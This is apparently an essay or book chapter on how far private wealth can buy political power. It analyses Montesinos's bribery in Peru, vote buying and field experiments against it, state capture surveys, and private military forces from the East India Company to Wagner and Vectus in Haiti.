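The figures for judges are partly guesswork, because the records are incomplete and don't show how often most judges were paid. For comparison, a member of Congress officially received about $9,000 a month, half of it for expenses.

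The three totals come to roughly $43 million a year. Even adjusted for inflation, that is less than the $102 million Sergey Brin gave to defeat California's wealth tax. But Montesinos was spending public money, not a private fortune. By 2000 his agency gave him about $1.1 million a month to use as he liked, and the military and the interior ministry added about $750,000 in unrecorded cash. He also took money from state contracts and from partners in arms deals.

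Montesinos could also offer favours that no private buyer controls. He arranged court rulings, settled tax problems and steered government advertising to friendly media. He controlled the armed forces mainly through promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. A billionaire without his office would probably have had to pay much more for the same obedience, so the Peruvian prices are a poor guide to what private wealth could buy.

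No court would enforce these bargains, so Montesinos found other ways to make people keep them. He usually paid by the month, so a seller who cheated would lose future payments. Channel 2's owners signed a contract for $500,000 a month and had to give him a letter of credit for the same amount. He could use the letter to get his money back if they broke the deal, and would destroy it once they had done what he wanted. He could also threaten to release the tapes, though doing so would be dangerous because they incriminated him too.

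### Why television cost more

Montesinos could choose which politicians to bribe. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties and five others to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. Because he was bribing only 17 of the 69 opposition members, he could replace anyone who asked for too much. He also had two more switchers than he needed, so none of them could threaten his majority by backing out alone. Dal Bó's developer also saves money by making sure no single vote decides the result.

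Judges were replaceable for similar reasons. Three of the five Supreme Court judges could decide a case, and in the lower courts Montesinos could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. By 1997, 73% of Peru's judges held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them.

Television was different because he needed every channel with a large audience. If one kept broadcasting damaging stories, most of what he paid the others would be wasted. Suppose controlling the news is worth $4 million a month to a buyer who needs all three of a country's channels. Any owner can ruin the plan by refusing, so each can demand a share of that value. If the buyer and the three owners split it evenly, each would get $1 million. If there were six channels and the buyer needed only three, he could play the owners off against each other, and the price would fall towards the least an owner would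 accept for the risk and the shame.

McMillan and Zoido's second reason is that television could turn the public against the government. Citizens can bring down a government if enough of them act together, but someone who learns of a crime alone has little reason to protest. A broadcast informs millions of people and lets each know that the others have heard. Newspapers reached far fewer Peruvians, and Montesinos did not bribe some of the serious ones. McMillan and Zoido argue that he needed to control television for his control of the courts to be worth anything, and that controlling television would have had some value on its own.

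The prices alone can't show how much each reason mattered. Television owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have tempted them, although their channels were deep in debt.

An owner who refused Montesinos's money could lose control of his channel. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. After the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a friendly judge gave control to minority shareholders. The seizure led to demonstrations in Lima and a protest from the US House of Representatives, which helps explain why Montesinos usually preferred to pay owners.

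### The channel he did not buy

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, was financially sound and valued its reputation, so it might have refused him anyway. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then began showing it too. Fujimori later fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

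The tape was only one cause of the government's fall. The economy had been weak since 1998, and Fujimori had just won an election so obviously rigged that it set off street protests. In Ukraine, secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma came out the same year and drew thousands of demonstrators, but he stayed in power.

Peru's case does show why a bought government is hard to keep. The buyer has to pay each independent institution separately and go on paying, and every payment creates another person who can expose him. If each of n accomplices has a probability p of talking in a given year, the chance that all of them keep quiet is

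(1 − p)ⁿ

About 1,600 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their links to Montesinos. If each had only a 0.1% chance of talking in a year, the secret would have had about a 20% chance of lasting the year. This is only a rough guide, because real accomplices influence each other and most are afraid of prison. A leak does little harm unless someone publishes it, which is why one small channel outside Montesinos's control could be so dangerous to him.

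### Paying for a vote nobody can see

Buying an election means paying thousands of people. The secret ballot stops the buyer from checking how they voted, so they can take the money and vote for someone else.

In Chile before 1958, parties printed their own ballots, so landlords could tell how their workers voted. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in *Land and Power* (2008) that right-wing parties, which the landowners favoured, did much better in places where more people depended on landlords. After Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, the difference disappeared. The landlords were as rich as before, but they could no longer see how their workers voted.

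Vote buyers have found ways around the secret ballot. Some ask for a photograph of the marked ballot. Others have a voter smuggle out a blank ballot, which the buyer marks and gives to the next voter, who casts it and brings back a fresh blank. Buyers can also pay supporters to turn out, or opponents to stay at home, since anyone can see who goes to the polls.

More often, candidates rely on brokers, local people who hand out the money and know their neighbours well enough to guess who will keep a promise. In Paraguay, Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter used an experimental game to measure how strongly villagers felt bound to return a favour. They found that politicians tended to pay the villagers who scored high (*Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, 2012).

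Hiring a broker creates another commitment problem, because he may keep the money or spend it on people who would have voted for the party anyway. Parties can judge him by the results from his area, but only if the figures are detailed enough. Horacio Larreguy, John Marshall and Pablo Querubín found in a 2016 study of Mexico that two of the main parties gained more votes in areas where more polling stations gave them more information about their brokers.

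A simple formula shows how these losses add up. Let m be the payment a voter receives and c the share of the money that the broker keeps. Let u be the share of paid voters who would not have voted for the buyer anyway, and h the share of those who keep their side of the bargain. Each extra vote then costs

m / [(1 − c) × u × h]

At the same price per voter, vote buying can be a bargain or a waste of money. Candidates in Dodge County, Georgia, paid $40 per voter. If the broker kept a third of that, half the sellers were already supporters, and only one in five of the rest kept the bargain, each extra vote would cost $600. That is more than the $365 that Sides and colleagues estimated for television in presidential races. In a close-knit village, an honest broker might keep only 10%, 90% of the sellers might be people who were not already supporters, and 80% of those might keep the bargain.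 An extra vote would then cost about $62.

### Experiments with campaigns against vote buying

Researchers can't ethically buy votes at random, but they can randomise campaigns against it. Vicente, in *Is Vote-Buying Effective?* (2014), did this in São Tomé and Príncipe, a West African island country where vote buying increased after the discovery of oil. In one of his polls, 64% of respondents said they had seen it in their area, according to Green, in *Is Vote Buying Effective?*

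Before the presidential election of July 2006, São Tomé and Príncipe's electoral commission ran a campaign in 40 randomly chosen census areas, using leaflets that stressed that vote buying was illegal. Vicente's *Fieldwork in São Tomé and Príncipe (West Africa)* describes surveys before and after the election, with 1,034 interviews in 50 of the 149 census areas. He also compared official results from individual polling stations.

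The campaign reduced the influence of money on people's votes, lowered turnout and helped the incumbent. Vicente inferred that vote buying normally has the opposite effects, bringing people to the polls and winning more votes for the challenger. That follows only if the campaign worked solely by weakening vote buying. If an official warning also made some people think better of the authorities, or put them off voting, the results would partly reflect that.

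A much larger campaign in Uganda had a different political effect. Before the 2016 elections, civil society groups reached about half a million voters in 1,427 villages. *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely?* (2019), by Christopher Blattman, Horacio Larreguy, Benjamin Marx and Otis Reid, found that candidates offered as many gifts as before, but votes moved from well-funded incumbents, who did most of the vote buying, to challengers with less money. The researchers concluded that many people still accepted gifts but no longer felt obliged to vote for the giver, and that candidates had also changed their tactics in response.

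These results are compatible if a campaign against vote buying hurts whichever side relies more on buying votes. Uganda's incumbents had more cash. In São Tomé the incumbent may have needed cash less because he had other things to offer. IGC's *Is vote-buying always bad for development?* distinguishes vote buying from clientelism, in which a politician hands out favours after winning, usually to people he has dealt with for years. Clientelist bargains are easier to enforce because the relationship continues, and incumbents are better placed to make them. In a review of their field experiments in West Africa, Vicente and Wantchekon concluded that both practices seem to be effective and widely popular with voters.

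Telling voters to take the money and vote as they like doesn't always work. In a Philippine experiment that Allen Hicken and colleagues published in 2018, some voters promised not to accept money, while others promised to vote their conscience even if they took it. The promise to refuse money cut vote selling by about 11 percentage points in the race where payments were smallest. The promise to vote by conscience was significantly less effective. Promising to refuse worked less well in races with larger payments, so a rich buyer might overcome it by offering more.

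When both sides buy votes, much of their spending cancels out, as it does in television advertising. A voter who has taken $20 from each candidate has no particular obligation to either. Simon Chauchard's *Electoral Handouts in Mumbai Elections* (2018) describes candidates in a prisoner's dilemma. They doubt that their gifts win many votes but are afraid to be the only one who gives nothing. A rich candidate gains most from buying votes where his opponents can't afford to match him.

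### Moldova's elections

In October 2024 Moldovans voted on whether to make membership of the European Union a goal in their constitution. Moldova's police chief said that a network run by Ilan Şor, a fugitive businessman convicted over a $1 billion bank fraud, had sent about $39 million to some 138,000 people in two months, or roughly $280 each. About 1.5 million people voted, and the referendum passed by about 10,500 votes, so it would have failed if another 5,300 people had switched from yes to no. The network did not defeat the referendum, but its payments may have made the result much closer.

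Şor's money was probably not all his own. According to ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026), a report by international election observers, the authorities traced the schemes to Russia. The network used cryptocurrency and cards linked to accounts at a Russian bank, and organised voters through dozens of Telegram groups. Electronic payments let a buyer abroad pay voters without handing cash to local brokers, but they leave records, and a network of that size is hard to hide.

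Moldova toughened its penalties for vote buying before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Around that election, police and prosecutors carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people. The governing pro-European party kept its majority (Culeac 2025, *Moldovan Parliamentary Elections*). This is weak evidence that the vote buying had no effect, since nobody knows how the party would have done without it. But many people ODIHR interviewed thought the police work was effective, and its observers reported that the new penalties were widely seen as a strong deterrent.

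The defence against vote buying also had drawbacks. Two days before the election, the electoral commission removed one party's candidates from an opposition list and cancelled another party's registration, citing suspected illegal funding. The second party lost its final appeal a few hours before the polls closed. ODIHR concluded that the timing had limited both parties' right to an effective remedy. A government that can exclude rivals for taking illegal money could also misuse that power against rivals who took none.

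### Firms that buy laws

Businesses can bypass voters and pay officials directly. In *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann studied state capture, in which firms pay officials privately to shape laws and regulations. They distinguished it from administrative corruption, in which firms pay officials to bend existing rules.

Their evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. It asked managers whether six kinds of corruption had significantly affected their business, including the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions. The researchers averaged the six answers into an index for each country and counted "captor" firms, which reported making such payments themselves. *Capture al Estado, capture el día* (2001), a Spanish version of the paper, gives these figures for each country.

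| Country | Average share of firms affected | Captor firms |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 41% | 24% |
| Moldova | 37% | 12% |
| Russia | 32% | 9% |
| Ukraine | 32% | 12% |
| Poland | 12% | 9% |
| Belarus | 8% | 2% |
| Hungary | 7% | 4% |
| Uzbekistan | 6% | 2% |

Poland and Russia had the same share of captor firms, but more than twice as many Russian firms said capture affected them. The share of captor firms is therefore a poor measure of the damage, since one powerful company can do more harm than many small ones competing to bribe the same officials.

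Firms that bought laws seem to have benefited where the practice was common. In high-capture countries, these captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure, according to Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition*. They had few such advantages in low-capture countries. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, and their property was less secure on average.

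The survey can't prove that capture caused these differences. Fast-growing firms have more money for bribes, and half-finished economic reforms could have produced both slow growth and corrupt politics. Captor firms in high-capture countries were more likely than other firms to open new plants and develop new products, so some of their growth may have come from being better businesses.

Captors were mostly newer private firms with insecure property rights and few officials they could turn to for help. Another group of firms, often large and state-owned, said they could influence laws but did not mention paying to do so. Only 21 of the 343 firms in either group were in both, so bribery seems to have been a substitute for connections. More recent definitions of state capture emphasize those connections more. Ismail (2025) describes it as close collusion between the state, usually its executive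 branch, and a narrow group of outsiders, usually rich businesspeople. It is often hard to tell which side is using the other.

Belarus and Uzbekistan had low figures for state capture even though neither had clean or democratic government. The researchers' explanation is that firms had little chance of capturing the state because private business was small and the state was very strong. Among countries that had reformed their economies to a similar degree, capture was much less common where people had more civil liberties. Capture was most common in countries between these extremes, where businesses had become rich but courts, the press and rival parties were still too weak to stop them.

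## Can private wealth buy an army?

A firm that bribes officials to pass a law still depends on the state's police and courts to enforce it. A rich person could instead try to hire armed men. Private money has paid for guards, battles and attempted coups, and some companies sell military services openly. But in recent decades, a government has usually paid for or permitted the hired forces that achieved much. Private attempts to seize a country with hired soldiers have mostly failed within days. Drug cartels have done better, partly because few try to take over a national government.

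### Who pays and who decides

A private military company is a firm that sells armed services, military training or combat support. In *Corporate Warriors* (2003), Peter Singer sorted these firms by how close they come to the fighting. Some fight or command troops in battle, some train and advise, and others supply food, transport and repairs. Most of the work is unarmed. McFate reports in *Mercenaries and War* (2019) that only 2,002 of the nearly 50,000 contractors who worked for the US military's Central Command in 2018 carried arms. McFate, a former contractor, sees no firm line between armed contractors and mercenaries, because anyone with the skills for one job can do the other.

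Who controls a private force matters more than what it is called. Deborah Avant argued in *The Market for Force* (2005) that hiring private forces shifts control over violence, often towards the people who choose and pay the contractors. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) distinguished between owning the means of violence and deciding how to use them. A modern state owns its army and decides how to use it. A privateer owned his armed ship but needed a government's authority to attack enemy trade with it, while a pirate acted on his own authority. A mining company that hires licensed guards resembles a privateer, while a billionaire who hires soldiers to overthrow a president is closer to a pirate.

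Such a billionaire could afford the soldiers' pay. McFate cites an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, that an infantry battalion costs $110 million a year at war and a comparable private unit costs $99 million. At the private rate, $10 billion would pay for about 100 battalions for a year. But contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan worked alongside the US military, which had bases, aircraft and legal authority. A private employer would have to obtain these himself.

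### The East India Company

The East India Company, which English merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, is the strongest evidence that private money can become military power. It started with a handful of guards at its trading posts and had 250,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The historian William Dalrymple's figure for 1803 varies by source. It is nearly 200,000, twice the size of the British army, in a Lowy Institute review of his book *The Anarchy* (2019), but 260,000 in Open's *The First Predator*. No private company since has had an army of comparable size.

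The merchants funded this army with money from Indian bankers and taxpayers rather than their own savings. In Dalrymple's account, Bengali bankers gave the Company more than £4 million to remove the ruler of Bengal, whom they disliked, and it defeated him at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. In 1764, about 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000 at Buxar, and the next year the weak Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province. The Company could now use Indian taxes to pay soldiers, who could conquer more land to tax. Within a decade of Plassey, the force the bankers had hired was plundering Bengal for itself.

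The Company also depended on the British state. Its royal charter authorised it to wage war, the Crown lent it regiments, and Parliament rescued it from bankruptcy in 1773. Men who had grown rich in India bought seats in Parliament, which helped maintain that support. But each rescue or renewal of the charter gave ministers a chance to tighten their control. From 1784 a government board supervised the Company's rule in India, and by 1833 Parliament had ended its trading monopolies. Under an 1853 law, the Company held its territories only in trust for the Queen until Parliament decided otherwise, according to the opening of the UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* (1858).

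In 1857 much of the Bengal Army, the Company's largest, mutinied. Britain put down the revolt after a brutal war, and the 1858 Act transferred the Company's territories and forces to the Crown. The Company petitioned against the Act but did not fight it. Its officers were British subjects with families and property at home, and they were unlikely to fight the Crown for the Company's shareholders. Thousands of its European soldiers protested that the government had transferred them like livestock, without their consent or a new enlistment bounty, and about 10,000 took their discharge.

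So private investors did obtain an enormous army, but it took them about 200 years, a collapsing empire to conquer and a charter the state could revoke.

### How states suppressed private violence

Thomson writes that people bought and sold military manpower on an international market for six centuries before 1900. Rulers encouraged this because privateers, mercenaries and trading companies brought them wealth and power without the need to bargain with their own subjects. Then the rulers found they could not control the groups they had licensed. Some privateers became pirates, and private forces sometimes turned on the state.

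In Thomson's account, the pressure to disarm these private forces came mainly from other rulers, not society. A government that claimed a monopoly of force at home could no longer disclaim responsibility when armed men left its territory to attack a neighbour. States dealt with each practice separately, without a general plan to end private violence. For example, most major European powers gave up privateering in 1856, after the Crimean War. Other historians put more weight on the growth of navies and of trade between empires, which made plunder less useful.

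McFate dates the change much earlier than Thomson does, arguing that states began to replace mercenaries with standing armies after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Thomson's dates fit the East India Company better, because the company's army was at its largest about 150 years after Westphalia.

Thomson also describes the end of filibustering, the nineteenth-century practice of raising a private expedition to conquer foreign land. The American adventurer William Walker landed in Nicaragua in 1855 with about 60 men, joined one side in a civil war and made himself president the next year. His government took the Nicaraguan property of a steamship company controlled by the tycoon Cornelius Vanderbilt and gave it to Vanderbilt's rivals. Vanderbilt stopped the ships that brought Walker's recruits and sent agents to help Costa Rica's army capture the river steamers. Walker surrendered in 1857,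 and a Honduran firing squad shot him in 1860. Vanderbilt's money was effective largely because Costa Rica supplied the soldiers.

### Modern cases

The table compares the best-known cases since the 1970s. Many of the figures come from press reports or from people involved in the operations, so they are rough.

| Case | Who paid | Price | Hired force | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comoros, 1978 | An exiled former president and his backers | Uncertain | About 50 | Replace the government | Succeeded |
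| Executive Outcomes, Sierra Leone, 1995–97 | Government | $1.2 million a month, plus shares in mines | A few hundred | Defeat rebels | Drove rebels back; a coup followed its departure |
| Sandline, Papua New Guinea, 1997 | Government | $36 million | About 70 | Retake a rebel-held island | The national army expelled it |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | Private investors | Reportedly a few million dollars | About 85 | Replace the president | Police arrested most of the men before the attack |
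| Kolomoisky, Ukraine, 2014–15 | A billionaire governor, alongside the state | Reportedly up to $10 million a month | Perhaps 2,000 | Defend a region | Region held; he lost his post |
| Gambia, 2014 | A Texas businessman and other exiles | About $220,000 | About a dozen | Replace the president | Guards defeated the attack |
| Silvercorp, Venezuela, 2020 | Opposition representatives, who withdrew | $213 million promised, about $50,000 paid | About 60 | Capture the president | Failed within days |
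| Wagner, Ukraine, 2022–23 | Russian state | About $1 billion in a year for pay | About 50,000 | Fight Ukraine | Took Bakhmut, then mutinied |
| Vectus, Haiti, 2025–26 | Government | $52 million for the first year | Nearly 200 | Retake land from gangs | Gangs left some districts; operation continues |

Executive Outcomes, a South African company, is the strongest case for the private military industry. Sierra Leone's government hired it as rebels approached the capital, and it drove them back and recaptured the main diamond fields. McFate contrasts its fee of $1.2 million a month with the $47 million a month that a UN force cost. That comparison is too favorable to the company, which left in early 1997 under a peace agreement. Within months, Sierra Leone's own soldiers overthrew the elected government. The later UN mission kept up to 17,500 troops there and stayed until 2005. The company's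 admirers say it would have prevented the coup if the government had kept it on. That may be true, but the government would also have had to keep paying it.

According to McFate, mercenaries with helicopter gunships drove the jihadist group Boko Haram out in Nigeria in a few weeks, which the army had failed to do in six years. But Boko Haram and its offshoots were still killing people there years after the mercenaries left.

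Papua New Guinea's government hired the British firm Sandline to end a rebellion on the island of Bougainville, the site of a huge copper mine. The national army, which was short of money and equipment, objected. In March 1997 its commander, Jerry Singirok, had Sandline's men arrested and demanded that the prime minister resign. The prime minister stood aside and then lost his seat at the next election. Sandline still collected most of its money because an international tribunal ruled that the state had to honour the contract, but someone who finances a coup could not count on a tribunal to recover his money.

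### Coups for hire

The French mercenary Bob Denard came closest to showing that private money can buy a country. In May 1978 he landed in the Comoros, islands with about 300,000 people, and restored the exiled former president, Ahmed Abdallah, who had helped to finance the expedition. Denard's men then ran the presidential guard for eleven years, but South Africa paid for the guard and France tolerated it. In 1989, after deciding to disband the guard, Abdallah died of gunshot wounds in his office with Denard in the room. France forced Denard to leave within weeks, and a French court later acquitted him of murder. When he came back with another small force in 1995, French troops captured him in about a week.

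In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British officer who had helped to run Executive Outcomes, and his fellow plotters tried something similar in Equatorial Guinea, which by then had oil. They planned to replace the president with an exiled politician. One of the recruits told the South African, British and American authorities about the plot, according to McFate. Zimbabwean police arrested Mann and his men when their plane landed in Harare to collect weapons.

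The Silvercorp landing in Venezuela was even less secret. Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, had signed an agreement with representatives of the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who say they later ended it. Goudreau went ahead with about 60 men, mostly Venezuelan deserters who had trained in Colombia. A Venezuelan politician had described the camps on television weeks earlier, and the Associated Press reported the plan two days before the boats left. Venezuelan forces killed or captured most of the men. Because the payer had withdrawn, this failure shows little about what a well-funded force could do.

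Secrecy gets harder as a plot grows. By the same rough calculation as for Montesinos's accomplices in Peru, if each recruit has a 2% chance of informing, a group of 70 has about a 24% chance of keeping the secret, and a group of 500 about one in 24,000. A force large enough to occupy a country is therefore too large to hide. Plotters with a smaller force have to hope that the target's soldiers will not fight, as the Gambian plotters mistakenly did.

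### A billionaire's battalions

Ihor Kolomoisky, a Ukrainian banking and oil billionaire, is the best recent example of someone using a private fortune to pay for effective troops. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine's government made him governor of the Dnipropetrovsk region. He helped fund volunteer battalions and offered $10,000 for each captured Russian agent. The national army was extremely weak at the time, and many Ukrainians credited him with preventing separatists from taking the region.

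Kolomoisky spent his money with the state's approval. The main battalion was a police unit under the interior ministry, and its members were mostly local people defending their own country, so his money added to a motive they already had. In March 2015 the government moved to curb his influence over two oil companies that it partly or wholly owned, and armed men appeared at both headquarters. McFate describes the takeover at one of them, UkrTransNafta, as a billionaire using private warriors to protect his financial assets. President Petro Poroshenko dismissed Kolomoisky as governor within days. Kolomoisky could pay men to occupy an office building, but the battalions did not fight to keep him as governor, because their members had volunteered to fight Russia and had no reason to fight Ukraine.

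McFate warns that "the super-rich could become superpowers" if the market for force keeps growing, but his evidence is stronger for a growing market than for private superpowers. Kolomoisky is the only billionaire in McFate's survey who used hired fighters against a rival. Most of the large forces McFate describes worked for Russia, the United States, the United Arab Emirates or other governments, and the companies he lists mainly wanted guards.

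### Wagner and its mutiny

The Russian state paid for Wagner, though it looked like a private army because its boss, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a rich businessman who insulted generals in public. After Wagner's mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said the state had fully financed the group and had spent 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, on its pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin also needed the state's permission to recruit about 40,000 convicts from its prisons, and he complained when the defence ministry sent him too few artillery shells.

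In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's control over them. His men took over the army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Few soldiers tried to stop them, and no significant army unit joined them. After about a day Prigozhin accepted a deal and turned back. He died two months later when his plane crashed, and the state took over most of his operations.

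The mutiny shows how dangerous a hired force can be, even to a powerful employer. It is much weaker evidence that a private person could build such a force, because Prigozhin's soldiers, shells and money all came from the government he was defying.

Wagner's 2018 attack on a gas plant in Syria, where about 30 American special operations troops were stationed, can also be read two ways. McFate stresses that the Americans needed four hours and repeated waves of aircraft to repel 500 mercenaries with tanks and artillery. Yet no American died, and the attackers had no air cover. Russia could have provided it but chose not to, and a private employer would have had none to provide.

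### Erik Prince in Haiti

Erik Prince, who founded the American security company Blackwater, now runs Vectus Global, which Haiti's government hired to fight the gangs. Coto (2025) reported that Vectus would send nearly 200 people, and the US government said it was neither funding nor overseeing them. The Haitian watchdog group FJKL put the first year's price at $52 million, or about $260,000 per person for a force of 200. Blaise (2026) reported the $52 million figure in *Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’* but had not been able to verify it.

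The contractors work with Haitian police and attack mainly with small explosive drones. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and 43 adults who apparently did not belong to criminal groups (Hürriyet Daily News, *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes*). By October 2026 there had been more than 2,000 strikes (Isenberg 2026, *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs*). A few hundred people could not have done this much damage so cheaply with the weapons of the 1990s.

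It is less clear whether the campaign has won much ground. The gangs still held about 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, in March 2026. They have since left some central districts, and a cleric quoted in Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) said drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint outside the city. But he doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken. Salvadoran troops and a UN-backed force are also in Haiti now, so the contractors can't take credit for all of the gains.

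Prince wants a lasting role in Haiti. He said in August 2025 that he had a ten-year deal to fight gangs and then help restore tax collection, according to Reuters' *Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (2025). A Haitian official told the Miami Herald that nobody had signed such a contract. FJKL later described a ten-year customs agreement with a consortium that it linked to Vectus. The consortium would receive 3% of the value of recorded imports. It would also receive 20% of any customs revenue above $458 million for the first three years, and 15% after that. If imports were $4 billion a year, the first fee would bring in $120 million even if tax collection did not improve. In the first three years, an extra $100 million in customs revenue above the threshold would add only $20 million. Prince also made a deal in April 2025 to help the Democratic Republic of Congo collect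 taxes from mines, according to *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*.

Like the East India Company in 1765, Vectus sells force and takes a share of the taxes. But the East India Company soon had 20,000 soldiers in Bengal, and the emperor was too weak to dismiss it. Vectus has about 200 people, and it depends on Haiti's prime minister for its contract and on the US State Department for an export licence. The American ambassador said Vectus had received the licence, according to Peoples Dispatch (2026).

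### Weapons and bases

Heavy weapons are difficult to buy without a government's help. Manufacturers usually need an export licence, and the exporting state normally asks for an end-user certificate, in which the importing government confirms that the weapons are for its own use. Executive Outcomes could fly helicopter gunships in Sierra Leone because it was working for the government. Mann's group had to stop in Zimbabwe for rifles, and the police arrested them there.

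A private army also needs somewhere to train and permission to fly. A state that provides them could face retaliation from the target, so it will probably want a say in what the army does. The buyer then has a state as a partner, and that state can close the airfield.

Explosive drones weaken this limit because people can assemble them from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars, and a small group can use them to kill from a distance. Drones can't staff a checkpoint or collect taxes, though autonomous weapons might eventually change that.

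### Why hired soldiers turn on their employers

Niccolò Machiavelli, who helped organise Florence's defences around 1500, called mercenaries "disunited, ambitious, without discipline, unfaithful". Ten mercenary captains had defected from Florence in 1505 alone. McFate argues that Machiavelli managed them badly, and that the citizen militia he preferred collapsed against professionals in 1512. He adds that the English captain John Hawkwood served Florence faithfully for about two decades. But in 1375 Hawkwood had taken 130,000 florins from Florence in return for leaving it alone. Siena had to buy off mercenary companies 37 times between 1342 and 1399.

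The temptation to betray an employer grows with the power of the force he hires. Suppose that staying loyal is worth P to a commander. If he rebels, he has a probability q of keeping a prize worth A, and otherwise he loses L. He has a reason to stay loyal when

P > qA − (1 − q)L

In an invented example, a company guards a gold mine worth $1 billion. If it stole the mine, the state's army would almost certainly take it back, so q is 1%. With L at $100 million, the right-hand side is −$89 million, so the guards would stay loyal for ordinary wages. Now suppose the same company has conquered a small country for its employer. The country is worth $10 billion, and the company has a 50% chance of keeping it for itself. The right-hand side is now $4.95 billion, so the employer would have to pay that much to keep the company loyal.

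Rich people can trust their guards partly because a state enforces their contracts. An employer who defeats the state removes the main thing that kept his own soldiers loyal. He could divide them into rival units that watch each other, but rival units fight less well together.

Employers and mercenaries sometimes build trust by sharing a business, as Executive Outcomes did when it took part of its pay in shares of diamond mines. This works best when both sides can see the results. McFate reports that in Afghanistan, officials believed one security company secretly paid the Taliban to attack NATO convoys so that NATO would keep needing guards.

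The clearest case of soldiers selling supreme power comes from Rome, where the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and auctioned his office. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. Armies in the provinces, which he had not paid, proclaimed their own emperors. One of them, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, and the guard abandoned Julianus 66 days into his reign.

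### Holding what soldiers seize

Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants of an area they want to pacify. The evidence for it is thin, but it gives a sense of scale. Port-au-Prince and its suburbs have about three million people, so they would need 60,000 police and soldiers under this rule. At $260,000 each, that force would cost $15.6 billion a year. Local recruits at $10,000 each would cost $600 million a year, which the richest people in the world could afford for decades.

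The difficulty is getting 60,000 local people to obey a foreign billionaire, and getting everyone else to obey them. Established governments need relatively few police because most people comply without being forced. A conqueror whom everyone regards as a thief would need more force to get the same compliance, and every strike or ambush would raise his costs.

### Drug cartels and local armies

Cartels show that private money can buy local force that lasts for decades. Rafael Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that Mexico's cartels had about 175,000 members, though many were not gunmen, and needed to recruit at least 350 people a week to replace their losses. In October 2019, Sinaloa Cartel gunmen overran Culiacán and forced the government to free Ovidio Guzmán, a leader's son, hours after soldiers had detained him.

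Several of the usual limits matter less to a cartel. It pays its men from the continuing income of the business they protect, so it does not have to run down a fortune. It recruits people who know the area and whose families it can threaten. Rifles and pickup trucks are enough for its purposes. Much of its money is held outside banks, where a government would find it hard to freeze. It also bribes police and officials instead of replacing them, because most cartels want the state to leave their business alone, and bribery costs far less than governing in the state's place.

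Even so, cartels cannot always control the force they buy. In the late 1990s the Gulf Cartel hired about 30 deserters from Mexico's special forces, who became known as the Zetas. They recruited others, built their own trafficking and extortion business, and by 2010 were at war with the cartel. In Haiti, politicians and businessmen paid gangs for years to deliver votes and protect property. The gangs then found their own income from kidnapping and road tolls, and no longer needed their patrons. Cartels are also vulnerable to a determined state. Mexican soldiers captured Guzmán again in 2023, in an operation in which 29 people died, by the official count.

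Cartels are a serious counterexample to the claim that only states can sustain armed force. But a legitimate billionaire would struggle to copy them, because he would need an illegal local business, or something like it, to keep his men paid and loyal. Cartels are better evidence of what someone could do where the state is already weak.

### The law on mercenaries and private armies

International law restricts mercenaries less than its reputation suggests. Article 47 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions denies them the right to be treated as prisoners of war, but does not make being a mercenary a crime. Its definition is also narrow, because a person must meet all six of its conditions to count as a mercenary. He must have been recruited specially to fight, take a direct part in the fighting, and want mainly private gain and expect much more than local soldiers earn. He must also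 be a foreigner who does not live in the territory, and must not belong to either side's armed forces or to another state's official mission. The historian Geoffrey Best mocked this definition as easy to escape. An employer can often avoid the label by enrolling his men in local forces, and Papua New Guinea planned to make Sandline's staff special constables.

The UN's 1989 mercenary convention goes further, making it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, including for plots to overthrow a government in peacetime. A billionaire who paid foreign soldiers to carry out a coup would clearly break it. But only about 40 states have joined, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The convention's definition of a mercenary also excludes citizens of the target country, so it would not have covered most of Silvercorp's men.

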